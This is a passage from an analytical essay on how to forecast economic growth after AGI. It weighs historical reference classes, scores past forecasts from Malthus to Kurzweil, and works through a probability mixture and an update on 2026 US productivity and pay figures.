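In *Relative Performance of Methods for Forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2015) found a smaller benefit from structured analogies, which improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgement. Accuracy improved much more when experts pooled their views, by 27% with anonymous rounds of forecasts and 54% with face-to-face discussion. These results disagree with the earlier ones about collaboration, perhaps because the tasks were different.

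This research gives only partial support to historical forecasts of an AGI economy. Listing several past cases and noting how each turned out before drawing a conclusion would probably help. But experts did best with cases they had experienced directly, and nobody alive experienced the start of farming or the Industrial Revolution. Participants in the experiments also chose from a short list of outcomes, whereas forecasts of growth after AGI range from 2% a year to an economy that doubles within weeks.

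Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people disagree about AI's future mostly because they read history differently, not because they know different technical facts. Their clearest example is the long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book came from Modis's research, but Kurzweil interpreted it as endless exponential growth, while Modis interpreted it as the middle of an S-curve, in which growth speeds up and then slows towards a ceiling.

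Exponential growth and an S-curve are hard to tell apart in early data. In the standard S-curve, something at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its full rate, and at 10% of its ceiling it grows at 90% of that rate. The ceiling becomes obvious only when growth is already slowing. Kurzweil said that he and Modis differed only over how long the levelling off would take.

Neither extending exponential growth nor predicting where growth will level off has a good record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Coal output had doubled about every ten years in the 19th century. At that pace the world would have mined nearly 6,000 times as much in 2025 as in 1900, but it mined a little over ten times as much. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected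 it to level off at around 72% of people. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. He had called the 72% figure notional, though his own method produced it.

Fisher and Severini conclude that science may never fully answer such questions, and that those who expect a transformation carry the heavier burden of proof. They are right that a past trend doesn't prove that it will continue. But several forecasts based on history gave dates and numbers, which can be scored even if their philosophical assumptions can't. The burden of proof also looks less one-sided once forecasts of little change are scored by the same standard.

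### What separates hits from misses

| Forecast | Pattern | Horizon | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthus, 1798: most people stay near subsistence | Population grows to match food | Indefinite, with a 100-year example | Missed within about 40 years |
| Adams, 1909: progress becomes vertical | Coal output doubling every decade | By 2025 | Missed |
| Keynes, 1930: incomes four to eight times as high | Compound growth | 100 years | On course |
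| Keynes, 1930: a 15-hour week | Richer people take more leisure | 100 years | Far off |
| Notestein and Davis, 1945: 3.3 billion people in 2000 | Population growth soon slows | 55 years | Much too low |
| Von Foerster, 1960: infinite population | Hyperbolic growth | 66 years | Close for about 33 years, then missed |
| David, 1990: computers will raise productivity late | Electricity | No date | Right, but the boom was earlier and shorter than the pattern |
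| Kurzweil, 2001: American growth above 3.5% and rising | Accelerating technology | From about 2002 | Missed |
| Modis, 2005: internet use levels off near 72% | S-curve | No date | Too low |
| Todd, 2025: 32% on FrontierMath | Continuing trends in AI | 21 months | Far too low |
| Mainstream forecasters, 2020s: American growth near 2% | 150 years of steady growth | A few years | Holding |

Eight of these eleven forecasts missed. Adams, von Foerster, Kurzweil and, on working hours, Keynes expected too much change. The other four, from Malthus to Todd, expected too little. A rule such as "history moves more slowly than people think" would have helped with half of the misses and made the other half worse.

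Forecasts that a growth rate would continue, such as Keynes's for income, did much better than the three forecasts that the rate would keep rising, all of which failed. It is too early to judge Hanson's forecast of a much faster growth mode, or the explosive growth predicted by Roodman's curve and the models of AI workers. But forecasting that a steady pattern will continue is reliable only while its causes last. Malthus made that kind of forecast and was wrong, even though he had a much longer record to rely on than the 150 years behind today's forecasts of 2% growth.

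Three of the failed forecasts also depended on how people would respond to being richer. Malthus and von Foerster expected them to have more children, and Keynes expected them to take more leisure. A forecast of explosive growth from AI workers that can be copied doesn't depend on birth rates, but it does depend on the owners of AI reinvesting a large share of their income. Competition may leave firms little choice but to reinvest, which makes this assumption safer than von Foerster's, though it is unproven.

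Three forecasts are too few to conclude much more. If forecasts of accelerating growth came true 63% of the time, three misses in a row would still happen about one time in 20. The three are also not independent, because each extended a smooth curve upwards from a period of fast growth, and none involved an AI that could do people's work. Their failure is a good reason to distrust a curve extended without a mechanism, but a weaker reason to reject a forecast that depends on AGI.

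These forecasts are also not a random sample. People remember von Foerster's for its doomsday date and Keynes's because half of his essay was so wrong, but they have forgotten thousands of dull, accurate forecasts of steady growth. How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is checked. Malthus still looked right in 1830, and in 1990 von Foerster's doomsday equation was within 6% of the true population after 30 years, a better result than most economic forecasters could claim.

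## How should rival reference classes be weighed?

The choice of reference class often affects a forecast more than anything the forecaster does afterwards. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) bases one of its growth scenarios for a climate model on past industrial revolutions. In its figures, annual growth in world output per person rose from 0.54% to 1.20% with the technological revolution that began around 1870, and from 1.20% to 2.50% with the digital revolution. Another doubling would bring it to about 5%.

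Robin Hanson's class also includes the Industrial Revolution, but he counts steam, electricity and the computer as a single growth mode. Foresight Institute's *singularity part 2* quotes a passage in which he therefore expects growth to speed up 60- to 250-fold instead of doubling. Neither way of counting is clearly right. Hanson extrapolates from only two jumps, and the climate study's jump after 1970 probably owes much to poorer countries catching up, since American income per person kept growing at about 2%.

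Forecasters who read the same description of future AI can disagree just as widely. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the superforecasters' median forecast for American growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% a year. One of them, the blogger Bayesian Investor, had answered a similar question with 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. Over 20 years, output would grow about 1.6-fold at the lower rate and 260-fold at the higher one. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), he attributes the gap partly to other participants relying too heavily on the most salient historical base rates. But one of his own models, Hanson's sequence of growth modes, is also based on history.

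### Reference class tennis

Hanson has argued about this for two decades with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects self-improving AI to become powerful very suddenly. In the mailing-list thread *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) argued that comparisons can be useful without nearly identical cases. He suggested that even for unprecedented events, a forecaster could collect past predictions of such events and count how many came true. Yudkowsky replied that if no class is obvious, a forecaster can't make one up and call the result an outside view.

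When Hanson and Yudkowsky continued the argument on their blogs in 2008, Yudkowsky objected to extending a trend past a change in its cause. Human engineers improved computer chips steadily for decades. If minds that think a million times faster took over the engineering, he would expect faster progress whatever the old trend had been. He accepted that he could conclude from this only that progress should speed up, not when or how fast. He asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes didn't continue, and Hanson put the chance of it not continuing at between a quarter and a half. A forecaster who adopts Hanson's class should therefore give substantial weight to other possibilities, as Hanson did.

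Yudkowsky later named the problem "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. A commenter called taw had classed self-improving AI with beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true, and so expected nothing much to happen. Hanson classed it with farming and industry and expected much faster growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious. Whatever happens, someone will be able to claim afterwards that their class was the right one. Yudkowsky suspects that people usually decide what they expect and then look for a class that supports it.

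His essay also contains a useful test of a reference class, which is whether the new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble each other. Students in one experiment expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they usually did. Their past essays pass the test, so they are an excellent guide to the next one. AGI fails the test with every class of past economies. Looms, electric motors and computers differ in many ways, but they all needed people to do the rest of the work, and AGI wouldn't.

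That makes the historical cases analogies, which deserve some confidence, but less than a true reference class. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, one character says that someone who has watched many people sleep can predict how long another person will sleep, but should be less sure about a cat. Another character replies that a poor estimate may still be the best one available.

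Some forecasters have proposed dropping the term "outside view". It now covers extending a trend, deferring to experts, and doubting anything that sounds like science fiction, although the experiments that made it respectable tested something much narrower. Critics of the proposal expect people to relabel the same arguments as "reference class forecasting". They are probably right, so a new name will help only if forecasters also say which class they chose and why.

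### Different classes for different outcomes

Hanson's best argument in the 2008 debate was that what counts as similar depends on the question. His example was a hammer. Its length and the weight of its head matter for working out how hard it hits, its conductivity matters for deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, and its colour and texture matter for hanging it on a wall. Yudkowsky worried that a grouping can have its conclusion built in, and said that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and AI "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there."

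A forecaster can reduce this danger by choosing the features to compare before she looks at what each class predicts. The five tests for copyable workers serve this purpose. The table rates how closely each class resembles an economy of copyable workers, but these ratings are judgements that others could dispute.

| Reference class | Supply of workers | Cost of keeping a worker | Who receives the income | More workers, more ideas | What stays scarce |
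|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry as growth accelerations | Partial: more output fed more people until about 1880 | Partial: most people lived near subsistence | No evidence | Good | Partial: land, then labour |
| Malthusian economies | Partial: grew with wages, but slowly | Good: wages drifted towards upkeep | Partial: landowners gained | Poor: the basic model takes technology as given | Good: land |
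| Industrial Revolution in Britain | Partial: machines multiplied quickly, people didn't | Poor | Partial: owners gained first | Poor: machines invented nothing | Poor: people became scarce |
| Electricity and the computer | Partial: machines only | Partial: computing became very cheap | Poor: workers kept most of it | Partial: computers helped researchers | Partial: work that machines couldn't do |
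| Slave plantations | Poor | Partial | Good: owners | Poor | Poor: labour was scarce |
| Horses and engines | Good: factories could always build another engine | Good: a horse had to earn its keep | Partial: horses never received any | Poor | Poor: people became scarce |
| Oil states | Poor: oil runs out | No evidence | Good: whoever controls the state | Poor | Partial: the resource itself |

No reference class does well on every test, so a forecaster who uses one for every question will sometimes use it where it fits badly. Growth depends mostly on how fast the supply of workers can rise and whether they produce ideas. The long record of farming and industry is the best guide to both, while the computer shows how weak links can limit growth. For wages, the Malthusian economies and the horses fit better, because the question is what a worker earns when a substitute is cheap and plentiful.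 Plantations and oil states are the best evidence on ownership. Electricity is the best guide to how long firms take to reorganise, which the five tests don't cover.

The separate forecasts still have to be consistent with each other. Someone who expects Malthusian wages but 2% growth has to explain how an enormous new workforce could add so little to output. She could argue that a few bottleneck tasks will hold the economy back, but then people who do that scarce work should be well paid. Her growth forecast also matters for workers' incomes, which can rise with fast growth even if labour's share falls a lot.

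### The argument from ignorance

Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving offers an argument for people who distrust all the reference classes. In the data David Roodman used, world economic growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Anyone in 1400 or 1900 who ruled out unprecedented growth rates would have been wrong. Since nobody can fully explain why growth rose and then steadied, Davidson gives some probability to another increase.

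Even if growth rose in a few separate steps rather than accelerating continuously, a forecaster who rules out another step needs a reason. Being unable to imagine a cause is a weak reason, because people in 1600 couldn't have imagined modern industry. Economists have also described a possible cause, since most of their models produce explosive growth if AI can replace people completely.

Davidson also shows that some very low estimates follow from a modelling choice. Two statistical forecasts he examined assume that growth always returns to a fixed long-run average. They predict about 2% a year up to 2100 with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, which puts growth of 30% more than 25 standard deviations away. Such a model would fit a constant average even to data where growth was clearly speeding up, so its narrow range is not evidence against an acceleration.

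One objection is that the argument supports a slowdown equally well. World growth has fallen since the 1960s, and the fall may not be over. Davidson agrees, and thinks a slowdown is the most likely outcome without advanced AI.

Another objection is that forecasters know more than the argument from ignorance assumes. Davidson puts more weight on the explanation from falling birth rates than on ignorance. But anyone who accepts that explanation has a more specific reason to expect copyable workers to speed up growth. The argument from ignorance is therefore most useful to people who reject the models, because it gives them a reason not to put the chance of faster growth at zero.

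The most serious weakness is that "some probability" could mean 1% or 40%. The historical curves don't determine the probability or the date. Roodman's model puts the median date for the first year of explosive growth at 2043, but when Davidson adjusted for how slowly the world economy is growing, the forecast moved about 40 years later.

To estimate the probability of explosive growth, Davidson had to add judgements about AI. He thought the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2100 was more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth was more than one in three, which together give more than 10%. His best guess for explosive growth was about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this figure as conditional on advanced AI, but in Davidson's summary it isn't. He wrote in 2021, and AI has improved very quickly since. Someone who is now nearly certain that AGI will arrive this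 century would get more than one in three from the same reasoning.

### A worked mixture

A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on one class can give each a weight and average their forecasts accordingly. In this example, the outcome is growth above 30% a year at some point within 20 years of AGI, and all the numbers are invented to show how the method works. Plantations, horses and oil states get no weight because they offer little evidence about growth. Malthusian economies get a fairly high probability because a workforce that multiplies quickly would raise output quickly, unless land or energy ran short.

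| Reference class | Chance of growth above 30% | Balanced weights | Weights favouring recent technology | Weights favouring the long-run record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry as growth accelerations | 60% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Malthusian economies | 50% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Industrial Revolution in Britain | 15% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Electricity and the computer | 2% | 30% | 55% | 10% |
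| None of these | 25% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Total** | | **29%** | **15%** | **45%** |

With balanced weights, the total is 0.30 × 60% + 0.10 × 50% + 0.20 × 15% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.10 × 25%, or about 29%. The other two sets of weights give 15% and 45%, so people who agree on what every class implies can still reach totals that differ threefold. Moving ten points of weight from electricity (2%) to the growth accelerations (60%) adds 5.8 points to the total.

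The probabilities matter too, but mainly the high ones. Halving the 60% cuts the balanced total to 20%, while raising electricity's 2% to 10% adds only about 2 points. A forecaster short of time should therefore focus on the long-run record and the growth models rather than on whether electricity's probability is 2% or 4%.

The classes also overlap. The Industrial Revolution has its own row, but it is also one of the growth accelerations, and steam counts as a general-purpose technology alongside electricity. Adding classes that rely on the same event makes a mixture look better supported than it is.

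An average growth rate would hide most of the information in the mixture. If output grows 30% a year for 20 years in the explosive case and 3% a year otherwise, it ends up 190 times as large in the first case and 1.8 times as large in the second. With a 29% chance of the explosive case, the average is about 56 times, which is close to neither. The median is 1.8 times, so a forecaster whose median is 3% growth can still think there is a substantial chance of an explosion. A government planning its pensions or taxes needs to see both cases.

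### Updating on productivity and pay

New evidence should shift the weights if it was more likely under some classes than under others. The forecaster estimates how likely the evidence was under each class, multiplies each class's weight by that probability, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%.

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is what one would expect from electricity and the computer, but it is also likely under the other classes, because growth rose very slowly in the early Industrial Revolution, and in most growth models it explodes only after AI can do nearly all work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a figure like this had a 60% chance under electricity and the computer, 40% under the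 growth accelerations and the Malthusian economies, and 50% under the other two rows. The balanced total would then fall from 29% to 25%.

A single quarter is even weaker evidence. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 3.6% for the same quarter, which implies that the previous three quarters averaged only about 1.6%. In manufacturing the rate was 0.3%. A forecaster could cite 3.6% to argue for an acceleration or 0.3% to argue against one, so she should decide which measure to use before the figures come out.

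Many of the effects that economists expect from AI are smaller than these swings. In the most modest scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which is based on work by Daron Acemoglu, AI adds about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth over ten years. In another, it adds 0.68 points. With only a few quarters of data, we couldn't tell these scenarios from each other or from no effect, though we could easily tell both from the 30% annual growth that the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested is possible by the end of the decade.

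Pay figures bear on the separate question of who receives the income. Newsroom America reports that labour cost per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7% while output per hour rose 3.6%, which implies that hourly pay rose only about 2.9%. Unless prices fell at least as fast as those costs, workers' share of the income from these businesses shrank.

A forecaster would expect workers' share of income to shrink if income were starting to move to the owners of AI. But the share was already falling before recent AI, and a boom in profits could also lower it for a few years. Suppose she had put the chance of a large shift of income towards owners at 40%, and thought a quarter like this one had a 50% chance of occurring if that shift was under way and a 40% chance if it wasn't. She should then raise her estimate of a large shift to about 45%. A fall of several percentage points within a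 few years would be much stronger evidence, because past declines were slower.

### Measurements that would separate the classes sooner

National growth and pay shares will be slow to reveal which class fits, since AI companies are still a small part of the economy. Other measurements would probably move first:

- **Growth by industry.** Before industry raised Britain's overall growth, manufacturing was growing much faster than the rest of the economy. If AI is about to cause explosive growth, some sector that could become most of the economy should be growing about 30% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* tracks how efficiently each industry uses its workers and machines. Its 2025 results came out only in late 2026, but gains across many industries would be more informative than one good national quarter.
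- **Capital's share of income.** In one model that Davidson examined, growth accelerates without limit once capital's share passes 75% in both production and research. It was about 40% when he wrote and had risen about 5 points in 20 years, a pace at which it would take 140 years to reach 75%. A sharp rise would suggest that AI was replacing workers faster than computers did.
- **How quickly AI and robots can build more chips, robots and power plants.** If this time fell from years to months, comparisons with electricity would look much weaker, even if the national figures hadn't moved.
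- **Pay and training in different trades.** Handloom weavers' pay rose before it collapsed, and horse breeders cut back long before the horses disappeared. If pay rose for electricians and carers while fewer students trained for office work, the weavers would be a good guide. Falling pay in both would point to the horses.
- **Profit margins on AI services.** High margins that lasted would suggest that owners could limit copying and keep the surplus from AI workers. Thin margins would suggest that customers, or the owners of chips, energy and land, were receiving it.
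- **The share of income going to land and energy.** A steady rise would favour the Malthusian comparison, because it would mean that the economy was running short of inputs it couldn't copy.

William Nordhaus used some of these ideas to build seven tests for an approaching growth explosion and applied them to American data up to about 2014. Five suggested that the economy wasn't heading for one, and the other two suggested that it might reach one around 2100. Repeating the tests on current data would take little work, and because they use prices, wages and investment as well as output, they could show a change before it appears in growth.
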